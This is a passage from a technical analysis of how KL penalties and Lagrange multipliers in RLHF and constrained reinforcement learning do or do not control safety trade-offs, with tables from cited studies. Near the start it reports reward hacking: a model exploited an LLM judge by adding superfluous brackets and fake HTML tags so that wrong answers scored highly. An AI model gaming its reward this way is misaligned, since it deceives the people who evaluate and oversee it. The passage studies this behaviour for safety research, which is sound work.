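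| Source of reward | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Checking program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

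Without a penalty, the larger model learned to exploit the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed to 1.9%. Models added superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags to get high scores for wrong answers. The KL penalty prevented the collapse. With the checking program, which is much harder to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and made little difference to the larger model's. The smaller model's results are averages of three runs. The larger model's results have no error bars, although a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be noise alone.

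None of these tasks involved harmful requests. The choice of β in such a run would probably reflect how much the developers trusted the reward, with a higher β indicating less trust.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the 2025 training reports for GLM-4.5 and OLMo describe dropping the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards so that the model could move further from its starting point. Kimi's developers kept the penalty for training stability. A β of zero in a mathematics run is therefore no evidence that a developer cared little about safety, though it would be more worrying in a run that relied on a learned reward model and had no other protection.

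A training method can include protections that β does not reflect. Wang and colleagues have no KL penalty in their objective. They add a bonus to the reward to hedge against errors in the reward model, and use KL divergence only to measure drift when deciding how large an error to allow for. Their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

When β is low but nonzero, the penalised objective can also favour a policy that has lost most of the reference model's variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers tasks where an output is either valid or invalid. The ideal policy would keep the reference model's variety among valid outputs, but a real network may be unable to represent that policy. Concentrating on a few valid outputs is much easier to learn, and as β shrinks, the objective increasingly favours this over staying close to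 the reference.

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward model makes very large errors. Suppose a useless response has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 10,000. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 10 to average reward. The divergence is only 0.013 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.0006. The other 99.9% of responses need not improve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this for heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Capping the divergence or adjusting β to reach a target divergence does not remove the problem, but a bounded or light-tailed reward does.

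### The same β in different code

Two programs can log the same β and apply different penalties. Programs do not calculate the KL divergence exactly but estimate it from the tokens the model samples. Let ℓ be the natural logarithm of a sampled token's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference. Three estimators are common:

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average effect when placed in the loss |
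|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | ℓ | Correct | None |
| K2 | ℓ² / 2 | Generally wrong | Correct |
| K3 | ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1 | Correct | Pulls towards the reference, but by a different measure |

A program can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which the training software differentiates and minimises. *SeRL* (2025) notes that GRPO adds the K3 estimate to the loss, while RLOO and Reinforce++ subtract the K1 estimate from the reward.

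Placement matters because a change in the policy affects the KL divergence by changing both which tokens the policy samples and the value of ℓ for each token. Differentiating an estimate in the loss captures only the change in ℓ. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that for K1 the gradient from this change averages to zero, because probabilities always add up to one. The penalty then adds noise to training but does not pull the policy towards the reference, whatever the value of β.

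K3 in the loss does exert a pull, but it minimises the divergence with the two policies swapped, KL(reference, π). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same gradients. The swapped penalty leads to a different best policy, and the log-odds formula no longer holds. To see by how much, suppose an assistant can refuse a request, for a reward of 1, or give a harmful answer, for a reward of 0, and the reference policy does each half the time. With exact gradients and a one-token response, the trained policy would give the harmful answer this often:

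| β | K1 in the reward | K3 in the loss | K1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.8% | 0% |

At β = 0.1, moving from K1 in the reward to K3 in the loss makes the harmful answer about a thousand times as common. This happens because the swapped divergence becomes very large when the trained policy almost stops doing something the reference policy often does, so it preserves common harmful behaviour more strongly.

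The pull from K3 also depends on the scale of its last two terms, exp(−ℓ) − 1. Tang and Munos multiply these terms by a constant k. The estimate is still correct on average for any k, but its pull in the loss is k times as strong. Two programs could therefore log the same β and the same average KL divergence while one penalised drift twice as heavily.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β from 0.05 to 1. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and where training was stable the results resembled those with no KL penalty. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both gave stable training, but K1 in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage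 over K3 in the loss averaged 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama on mathematics, and 19% for Qwen and 4% for Llama on science questions outside the training domain.

In asynchronous training, some of the training data comes from earlier versions of the policy, and none of the four set-ups gives a correct KL gradient. Two of them, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, still stabilised training at β = 0.005, while runs with no penalty became unstable. Developers of an asynchronous run may therefore have chosen β mainly to keep training stable.

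The effect of a logged β also depends on response length if the program averages the penalty over tokens. Brown and colleagues note that the divergence for a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, provided later tokens are not discounted. If a program averages instead of summing, a logged β of 0.05 on a 500-token response amounts to 0.0001 per nat for the whole response. Tang and Munos point out that even when the program sums, differentiating each token's penalty separately misses part of the gradient, because each token influences which tokens follow and therefore their divergence.

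The logged divergence has errors too. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) warn in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the simple sampled estimate is noisy enough to be negative, although the true divergence never is. An adaptive controller passes this noise on to β. Training with the researchers' lower-variance estimator was more stable and more often produced models with the best reward for their level of drift.

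Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy during training, which resets the measured drift to zero. If each round reaches its best policy, it multiplies the previous reference policy's probabilities by exp(r / β) and renormalizes them. Ackermann and colleagues show that i rounds therefore produce the same policy as one round with a coefficient of β / i. After ten rounds, a logged β of 0.1 would amount to 0.01 relative to the original model.

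In practice, resets did more than weaken the penalty. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with ordinary GRPO, and no fixed β did as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues think the extra training after each reset finds policies for which the reward model is more accurate. Whatever the cause, β / i describes the theoretically optimal policy better than it describes the model that training produces.

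### How much protection a drift limit gives

There is a good argument for penalising drift when nobody knows what harm to look for. A cost model can only penalise the kinds of harm it can detect, while a KL penalty discourages any large change from the reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) sets out the reasoning: if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference policy, a sufficiently small drift keeps it unlikely.

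How small the drift must be depends on how rare the outcome is. Suppose the reference policy produces a disastrous response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 and everything else 0. By the log-odds formula, the best policy at an ordinary-looking β of 0.1 produces the disaster 2.2% of the time, and halving β to 0.05 raises that to 99.8%.

A direct limit on divergence gives a firmer guarantee because it holds regardless of the reward model's scores. But keeping the probability of this disaster below one in 10,000 would require a limit of about 0.00036 nats. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy could produce it about 76% of the time.

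The argument also assumes that the reference policy is safe. Safe RLHF starts from Alpaca-7B, which often gives harmful responses, and a KL penalty towards a model like that makes it harder to train a safer one.

Even a reference trained to imitate trustworthy people may not be safe enough. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* analyses an ideal imitator that remains somewhat uncertain about what the people would do. In unfamiliar situations, it may give a noticeable probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common with only a small increase in KL divergence from the reference. In the paper's formal setting, preventing this requires a fairly tight limit on that divergence, and the limit can loosen only extremely slowly as the imitator gets more training data.

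## Where nonconvexity breaks the reading

The proof that a Lagrange multiplier equals the rate at which reward falls as the harm limit tightens assumed that every mixture of two policies is also an available policy. A neural network may be unable to represent some mixtures. The set of achievable reward and harm values can then be nonconvex, and a multiplier can be the correct slope at a point on the trade-off curve even though training with it as the penalty weight does not lead to that point.

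### A point that no fixed weight selects

Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a single-variable example. A system picks a number x between 0 and π/2 to minimize its loss, cos x, where loss is reward with the sign reversed. Its cost is sin x. Increasing x lowers the loss but raises the cost, so with a cost limit of 0.6 the best choice is the largest x within the limit, x ≈ 0.644, where cost is 0.6 and loss is 0.8.

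The lowest loss for a cost limit of d is √(1 − d²). As d grows, this loss falls at a rate of d / √(1 − d²), which is the problem's Lagrange multiplier. At a limit of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.75. Loosening the limit to 0.61 lowers the loss from 0.8 to 0.7924, or about 0.76 per unit of cost, so the multiplier closely approximates the tradeoff for a small change.

A developer who knew this price might set a penalty coefficient of 0.75 and expect training to find x ≈ 0.644. Training would try to lower the total of loss and weighted cost:

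| Choice of x | Loss | Cost | Total at weight 0.75 | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.644 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

At a weight of 0.75, the best constrained choice, x ≈ 0.644, is the worst choice for the penalised objective, because it gives the highest value of a total that should be minimised. Any weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. At a weight of exactly 1, these two endpoints tie, so no fixed weight leads to x ≈ 0.644.

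An adjustable multiplier can reach the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues started at x = 0.5 and λ = 0 and used an update rule with a strong proportional term. After 1,000 steps, both x and λ had the correct values at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. Without the proportional term, x either oscillated or got stuck at one end of its range.

The proportional term has the same effect as an extra penalty on the square of the overshoot. If that penalty is (ρ/2) × (sin x − 0.6)², it turns the peak at x ≈ 0.644 into a valley once ρ exceeds about 1.95. The extra penalty is zero when cost equals the limit, so the final λ does not reflect it. The log of a successful run would end with λ = 0.75, but that weight alone could not have kept x near 0.644. Freezing λ and training further, as suggested in "How multipliers are updated and what their history records", would reveal this because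 x would move away to one end.

A fixed penalty can also work if it applies only to overshoot, as in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. With such a penalty of weight w, the total is 0.8 at x ≈ 0.644 and 0.4 × w at x = π/2, so any w above 2 selects the right point. The paper proves that the best policy overshoots by at most ε if the weight is at least R_max / ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. Because the weight only has to be large enough, a logged value of 3 or 300 would produce the same x here, and neither is close to the tradeoff rate of 0.75 at that point.

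### Two prices at one limit

Suppose the system is allowed to randomise. If it picks x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise, its average harm is 0.6 and its average loss is 0.4, half the loss of the best single choice under the same limit. More generally, picking x = π/2 with probability d gives an average harm of d and an average loss of 1 − d. Loss then falls in a straight line as the limit rises, so the multiplier is 1 at every limit.

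The line is the convex envelope of the loss curve, meaning the highest convex curve that never rises above it. Ramirez and colleagues point out that fixed weights can only reach points where the trade-off curve touches its envelope, which in this example are the two ends. To tell whether a limit falls where the curve lies above its envelope, a developer would need to know the curve around that limit, and that requires solving the constrained problem first.

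The same example has a duality gap. For any λ ≥ 0, the lowest value of cos x + λ × (sin x − 0.6) is a lower bound on the loss of every x within the limit, because the second term is never positive for such an x. The bound is highest at λ = 1, where it is 0.4. The best single x has a loss of 0.8, so the gap is 0.4, and randomising over x closes it.

At a limit of 0.6, the correct multiplier is therefore 0.75 for a system that must settle on one x and 1 for a system that may randomise. The training method determines which value is logged. Updates with a strong proportional term settle at 0.75. With a method that finds the best x for each λ before changing λ, x would jump between the two ends while λ hovered around 1.

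The local multiplier is also a poor guide to large changes in the limit. In a convex problem, loosening the limit from 0.6 to 1 would lower the loss by at most 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, but here the loss falls by 0.8. Tightening the limit to 0 would raise the loss by at least 0.45 in a convex problem, but here it rises by only 0.2. Comparing multipliers between runs can mislead too. The multiplier is 0.10 at a limit of 0.1 and 1.33 at a limit of 0.8, so the stricter limit has the lower multiplier.

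Something similar can happen to the invented assistant if its developer makes it always give its most probible response, so that it must answer all wiring questions or none. At a limit of 1 it can only answer the storage questions, for a reward of 2, although the multiplier of 2 gives an upper bound of 3. A reader of the log would expect loosening the limit to 1.1 to raise the reward by 0.2, but the reward would not change, because answering every wiring question requires a limit of 1.5.

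That example exaggerates the problem, because users phrase their requests in many ways. An assistant that never randomises could still answer about half the wiring questions by answering some phrasings and declining others. The more varied the prompts, the closer it can get to any desired mixture.

### Why the gap closes over all policies

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) offers a strong theoretical reply to the concave example. It proves that the duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded, some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and training can choose among all possible policies, including randomised ones.

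Averaging the action probabilities of two policies can do worse than either policy, so the result is not obvious. Suppose a robot picks the left or right corridor and then opens door A or door B. It earns 1 if it goes left and opens A or goes right and opens B, and 0 otherwise. One policy always picks left and A, and another always picks right and B, so each earns 1. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that picks the corridor and door independently at random, which earns 0.5 on average.

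Paternain and colleagues instead average how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Only the first policy enters the left corridor, so the averaged policy always opens door A there and earns 1. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the averaged policy gets the average reward and average cost of the two original policies. This makes the curve of best achievable reward against allowed cost concave.

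They extend the result to networks that can approximate every policy. If the action probabilities differ by at most ε in total in each situation, the frequencies differ by at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount per step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1, which is half the largest possible difference. For long tasks, the guarantee is therefore informative only if the network is extremely accurate in every situation.

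The theorem also assumes a single, known transition model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere between two bounds and the policy has to do well in the worst case. The duality gap is zero when the bounds coincide but can be positive when they differ. Different policies can have different worst cases, so averaging their frequencies no longer averages their results.

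### A correct price that does not determine the policy

Even with no duality gap, the optimal multipliers may not lead to the best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two sites. From its base, it must go to site 1 or site 2, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every step is optimal, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

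In the Lagrangian, the agent earns 1 per step at the base, λ₁ at site 1 and λ₂ at site 2. The optimal multipliers are both 1, which is the correct tradeoff rate because one more percentage point of required time at a site means one less at the base. But with these multipliers the agent earns the same everywhere, so every policy has the same score, including one that stays at site 1 forever. If λ₁ were slightly higher, staying at site 1 forever would be the only best policy. If both were slightly lower, the agent would never stay at a site and would spend half its time at the base, leaving too little time to meet the requirements at the two sites.

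Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that no fixed weights can guarantee the required behaviour, and that standard multiplier updates do not in general converge to the best policy either. They therefore keep updating the multipliers after training. The policy takes the current λ as an input, and λ rises for a site that the agent has neglected. Over a long run, the agent meets every requirement with an average reward close to the best possible. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, so a developer cannot freeze λ at some step and rely on the policy for that value. Because the exchange rate keeps changing during use, a training log contains only part of its history.

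For a language model, a KL penalty removes this difficulty in the ideal problem, because each λ then has exactly one best policy. The difficulty can return when the policy has to be a neural network.

### How far a network's multiplier can be from the ideal one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, compare two optimal multipliers, one for a search over all policies and one for a search over the settings of a network. With a single constraint, their bound is:

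|λ_network − λ_ideal| ≤ √[(2 / μ) × (M + β + M × λ_network) × ν]

The parametrization gap ν measures how closely the network can approximate any possible policy. For each policy, some setting of the network must satisfy two conditions on every prompt: the total difference between their response probabilities is at most ν, and their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most ν. M is the largest size of any reward or overshoot. μ is the curvature of the dual function at the ideal multiplier, and equals the average variance of cost divided by β. μ must be positive, and the network's multiplier must be close enough to the ideal one for the curvature estimate to hold.

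Because of the square root, the bound shrinks slowly as ν falls. Take the earlier assistant that is allowed to answer a risky question 20% of the time, with β = 0.1, an ideal multiplier of 1.139, M = 1 and μ = 1.6. If ν is 0.01, the network's multiplier could be about 0.17 away from the ideal one. Reducing that to 0.017 would require a ν a hundred times smaller. With a multiplier 0.17 too low, an ideal policy would answer 57% of the questions instead of 20%.

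The bound on the duality gap is proportional to ν, and in this example it is only about 0.02. A network can therefore come very close to the best objective and still have a noticeably different multiplier. The bound also requires that some setting of the network satisfies the limit by more than M × ν.

*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) proves the same kind of gap bound for models that turn questions into database queries. It also notes that finding the best λ is a convex problem even when finding the best network is not. A λ curve that settles smoothly is therefore not evidence that the training problem is convex.

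Measuring ν is hard because its definition covers every policy and every prompt. A developer could train the network to imitate a chosen policy and measure the remaining error, but that error might come from imperfect training, and some other policy might be harder to imitate. Zhang and colleagues argue that ν should be small because very large models can approximate almost any function. But in their experiments they trained only small add-on matrices of rank 8, which restricts the policies that training can reach.

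The multiplier bound may still hold for a network that cannot represent strange policies. Its proof uses the assumption for only one policy, the ideal one at the network's own multiplier, and the network may represent that policy well.

### Safety requirements from 3 to 9

Zhang and colleagues also propose Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization (CAID), which trains the model for the current λ, measures the safety of the model's own responses, adjusts λ and repeats. They compared it with the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues, which estimates λ once from the reference policy's responses. They used both methods to train a version of Alpaca-7B for four passes over the data, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. CAID started from the one-shot λ and updated it using 64 responses to each of 600 prompts.

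The requirement was a minimum gain in average safety over the reference policy:

| Required gain in safety | Gain in safety, CAID | Gain in safety, one-shot | Gain in helpfulness, CAID | Gain in helpfulness, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | 0.35 | 9.27 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 3.47 | 1.88 | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 | 2.29 | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 | 5.23 | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 | 6.50 | 8.63 | 6.93 |
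| 8 | 8.73 | 9.29 | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 | 9.57 | 6.88 | 4.27 |

The one-shot models fell short of every requirement from 3 to 7. At a requirement of 3, the λ that should in theory have produced the required safety gain produced a gain of only 0.35 in the trained one-shot model. CAID missed only the requirement of 4, and its 95% interval there, 2.75 to 4.19, includes 4. The one-shot model was closer to the requirement of 9, although the paper describes CAID as closer to all the requirements. The CAID results for 3 and 4 are identical, intervals included, so they may come from the same model.

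In every row but one, the CAID model was both safer and more helpful than the one-shot model. The one-shot models were therefore probably below the trade-off curve, where a multiplier does not measure how much helpfulness must be given up for more safety. The comparison leaves out the KL penalty, but at β = 0.1 the CAID model would have to have drifted about 25 nats further than the one-shot model to cancel a helpfulness advantage of 2.5, as in the third row.

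These results are weaker evidence about ν. Zhang and colleagues compared safety gains with requirements but did not report how far apart the two multipliers were. Their theory also gives the one-shot policy an error bound smaller than CAID's by roughly a factor of two or more, although CAID did better in practice. Huang and colleagues got much better predictions from the one-shot method with the same type of model and scores. The difference between the two studies probably comes more from training details than from what the network can represent.

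### Sweeping fixed weights across eight tasks

In a study revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues measured trade-off curves directly on eight simulated robot tasks. In four, the robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four it runs under a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds per value. They also compared a chosen fixed λ, standard updates and PID control at two cost limits per task, bringing the total to 2,480 runs.

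The slopes varied within some tasks as well as between tasks. In the Circle task, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it. In the Button task, the slope was roughly constant. The Hopper curve was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A multiplier that fits one limit may be far from the slope at another limit in the same task.

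The Hopper curve looks nonconvex, but training with fixed weights could not have produced that shape if it had found the exact optimum for each set of weights. The researchers suspect that smoothing across highly variable seeds caused some irregularities in their curves. Training that stopped at a local optimum could also make the curve look nonconvex. Either way, the measured curve reflects the training method as well as the task. A preliminary test with a different learning algorithm gave a different curve for Circle.

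Next, they chose a fixed λ for each limit from the smoothed curves. The results for a limit of 25 were:

| Task | Chosen fixed λ | Average cost with fixed λ | Average cost with standard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 4.75 | 19.94 |
| Goal | 2.31 | 25.48 | 25.52 |
| Button | 4.33 | 14.11 | 26.73 |
| Push | 0.73 | 28.05 | 25.35 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 6.31 | 24.54 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 2.96 | 22.64 |
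| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 4.82 | 22.26 |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.52 | 27.75 |

The fixed λ missed the limit in Button, and by even more in five other tasks, where average cost was below 7. The problem is therefore broader than Spoor and colleagues suggest when they treat the Button result as an anomaly and attribute it to smoothing. Standard updates to λ kept average cost within about 5 of the limit in every task because they respond to the measured cost.

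Nonconvexity is one possible cause of the misses, but a nearly flat trade-off curve would have the same effect. In Circle, the PID runs had an average cost of 23.37, almost 19 higher than with the fixed λ, but their return was only about 1 higher. If the curve is that flat between the two points, a tiny change in λ can greatly change the cost, even in a convex problem.

The spread between seeds is better evidence that a weight does not determine behaviour in practice. For HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, ten runs with the same code and the chosen λ of 0.79 produced very different policies, with an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Knowing λ was not enough to predict whether a given run would meet the limit.

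### When a fixed coefficient misses for a simpler reason

Ramirez and colleagues also ran a sweep on a classification problem. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half in each of two classes, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%, which forced it to give up some accuracy. They tried the same 20 values, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, first as fixed penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier.

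No coefficient hit the 70% target. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. With the adjustable multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target, with an accuracy of 84.25%. The final multiplier was 1.83 in 14 of those runs and 1.86 in the other.

The five failures had step sizes of 0.001 or less, and their final multipliers ranged from 0 to 1.63. With a step size of 0.0001, the multiplier ended at 0.20, as the running-total formula predicts for 10,000 steps with a shortfall of about 0.2. Only the settled value of 1.83 is likely to be a real rate of tradeoff between the objective and the constraint.

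Unlike the concave example, this sweep is not evidence that every fixed coefficient fails. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well include a working coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The obvious candidate is 1.83, since the standard updates settled there without damping. But a developer would have to find that value first, and the accountability problem discussed in "What a usable record contains and who could ask for it" would remain.

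A fixed coefficient can also work in a nonconvex problem. The same researchers trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active. Raising the coefficient from 0.001 to 1 steadily lowered the active share from 84.5% to 25.3%. After seven training runs, they found that 0.221 gave 50.5%, within their one-point tolerance. Although the training problem was nonconvex, the trade-off curve had no visible dent near the limit.

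## One multiplier for many situations, and what happens when the situations change

Even when λ has settled at the right value, the constraint usually limits only the average harm score over the training prompts. The same λ then weights harm for every prompt, and its value depends on how often each kind of prompt occurred in training.

### What a limit on the average leaves out

Suppose the earlier assistant, which can answer or refuse a risky request, has β = 1 and the same rewards, costs and reference policy, but only 1% of the training prompts are risky and no reply to the others can do harm. A limit of 0.02 on average cost never binds, because answering every risky request would raise the average only to 0.01. The multiplier is therefore zero, and the assistant gives the harmful answer to 73.1% of risky requests. The logged average cost would be 0.0073, well inside the limit.

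Robots show the same pattern. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) trained robots to reach targets among obstacles while taking unsafe actions in at most 10% of steps. In one task, a method with a single multiplier met the limit on average, at 9.8%, but 47 of its 100 test episodes exceeded 10%. In another task, the expected costs from a batch of states under a single multiplier were spread almost symmetrically around the limit, so about half the states were above it.

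One remedy is to constrain more than the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires first-order stochastic dominance, which means the trained policy may not exceed any given level of cost more often than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy gives a disastrous response once in 1,000 responses. A policy that gave disastrous responses twice as often but made all its other responses safer could meet a limit on average cost, but it would fail this requirement. The requirement still allows disastrous responses as often as the reference policy gives them, so it is looser when the reference policy is less safe.

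### A multiplier for every state

Feasible actor-critic sets a separate limit for each starting state, which is the situation the system starts in, such as a robot's position and speed. For a language model, it would be the prompt. Each limit needs its own multiplier, λ(s). A robot can be in infinitely many states, so a neural network computes λ(s) from the state. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software library that includes the method, gives this network a final layer that keeps its output positive.

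Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the policy to raise this quantity, averaged over a batch of states:

reward − λ(s) × (expected cost from s − d)

The second adjusts the multiplier network so that λ(s) rises in states where expected cost exceeds the limit and falls in states where expected cost is below it.

If training works well, λ(s) goes to zero where the best policy stays below the limit, and settles at a positive value where the limit binds. In some states, no policy can meet the limit. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it starts 30 metres from an obstacle at that speed, it will crash under any policy, so the overshoot is always positive and λ(s) keeps growing. Ma and colleagues therefore use the network as a map of infeasible states, as *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control* did for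 motion planning. In their obstacle tasks, they set the threshold for treating λ(s) as infinite at 2, based on the scale of the reward and cost estimates.

In one illustration of the map, a robot meets moving blocks. λ(s) rises above the threshold as the blocks come near, and the robot turns and waits. Once a block moves away, λ(s) falls but stays positive while the robot steers around an obstacle, and it reaches zero as the robot approaches its target. Because this is a single episode, it shows the intended behavior but not how often the map is right.

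λ(s) is also a different kind of price from a single multiplier. Under the ideal conditions, loosening the limit for one state by a small unit raises the average objective by λ(s) times the probability of starting in that state. A λ(s) of 4 in a state that begins one episode in 1,000 adds only 0.004. The price of loosening every limit at once is the average of λ(s) over starting states, which is the closest counterpart to a single logged λ.

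In the two obstacle tasks, feasible actor-critic exceeded the 10% limit in 3 and 8 of 100 test episodes, compared with 47 to 77 for three methods that limit only the average. But only about 6% of its actions overall were unsafe, compared with 10% to 17% for the other methods, and it earned less reward. So some of the improvement may have come from extra caution everywhere, which a stricter limit on the average could also have produced.

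Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their 2022 evaluation of safety methods, because they built both versions on the same learning algorithm:

| Task | Unsafe steps, single λ | Unsafe steps, network | Return, single λ | Return, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | 27.17% | 1.07% | 897 | 979 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.03% | 0.02% | 232 | 214 |
| Flying along a path | 5.77% | 6.33% | 241 | 218 |
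| Navigating around hazards | 2.47% | 1.84% | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| Pushing a cube | 6.28% | 3.48% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Driving in traffic | 1.85% | 0.66% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The difference in safety is larger than the 95% confidence intervals only in the speed-limit and driving tasks, and the network had a lower return in four of the six tasks. The paper's own method, which combines a fixed penalty of 5 with a step that corrects unsafe actions, cut unsafe steps in the flying task to 0.17%.

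### Why the map can be wrong

Ma and colleagues prove that λ(s) grows without bound in an infeasible state, but a large λ(s) doesn't prove that a state is infeasible. λ(s) also grows where a safe policy exists but training has not found it. An infeasible state that training rarely visits gets few updates and may still have a small λ(s). The map is therefore least reliable in rare situations, which are the ones a single multiplier hides.

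Control engineers have an older way to define such a map, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a system may fail whatever its controller does. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) write in their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that the standard calculation has been practical only for systems with at most six dimensions, so researchers now train neural networks to approximate the answer.

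Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning combines this idea with a multiplier network. It replaces the expected total cost with the worst violation on the path ahead, and requires that violation to be zero from every state where some policy can make it zero. From all other states, it minimizes the worst violation. λ(s) should then be small where safety is achievable and large elsewhere.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes several weaknesses of this approach. It assumes that the environment and the policy are deterministic. Because only the worst violation counts, a robot that cannot avoid one bad collision has no incentive to avoid milder ones, and it may never return to safety even if it could. The paper's alternative minimises total discounted cost in states where a violation is unavoidable, and estimates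 the probability that the policy will ever break a constraint from each state. That probability is easier to check than λ(s), since an evaluator can run the system repeatedly from a state and count the failures.

The other problem is instability. In a 2022 evaluation, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the multiplier's learning rate could greatly worsen performance, especially with a multiplier network. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge oscillation, and they start training the network only once costs are near the limit.

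Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why using a network to output the multiplier λ(s) makes oscillation worse. As with a single multiplier, λ(s) lags behind the policy. The network also generalises, so raising λ(s) at a hazard raises it in nearby safe states. When the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the training data contains fewer examples of it, and the network can lose a penalty that is still needed.

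Their method, ALaM, has two parts. It adds a penalty on squared overshoot, with strength ρ, which responds to a violation immediately. It also stops adjusting the multiplier network directly by overshoot. Instead, it calculates a target for each state and trains the network to match it:

target = max(0, λ(s) + ρ × overshoot in s)

Suppose λ(s) is 1 and ρ is 2. An overshoot of 0.3 gives a target of 1.6, and a shortfall of 0.7 gives a target of 0. The target is also the weight that the policy update currently applies to harm in that state, because the squared penalty accounts for the difference between λ(s) and the target. Someone reading a log of λ(s) alone would underestimate the weight during a violation.

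The researchers tested ALaM on eight simulated robot tasks with five random seeds each. The published curves oscillate much less than those of the older multiplier network, and ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost among the methods tested. Oscillation increased when they kept the squared penalty but went back to direct updates, so training towards a target seems to matter.

They also drew maps of λ(s) around obstacles. In the older network's map, nearly everything looked dangerous at high speed. ALaM's map kept obstacles distinct from safe areas, and λ(s) near an obstacle rose with speed, as it should, since a faster robot needs more room to brake. The researchers call the multipliers well calibrated, but they base this on the maps looking physically sensible rather than on a comparison with measured failure rates.

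On ALaM's map, λ(s) inside an obstacle is lower at high speeds, because a fast robot leaves the obstacle sooner. This does not fit the infeasibility reading, under which λ(s) should grow without bound at any speed, since a robot inside an obstacle has already broken the constraint. The values there seem to reflect how much cost the robot accumulates, not how much reward it would lose under a stricter limit. ALaM's convergence proof does not cover these states, because it assumes a finite optimal multiplier. It also assumes that the problem is convex in the policy and that the network can represent λ(s) exactly.

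### Weights that vary with the prompt

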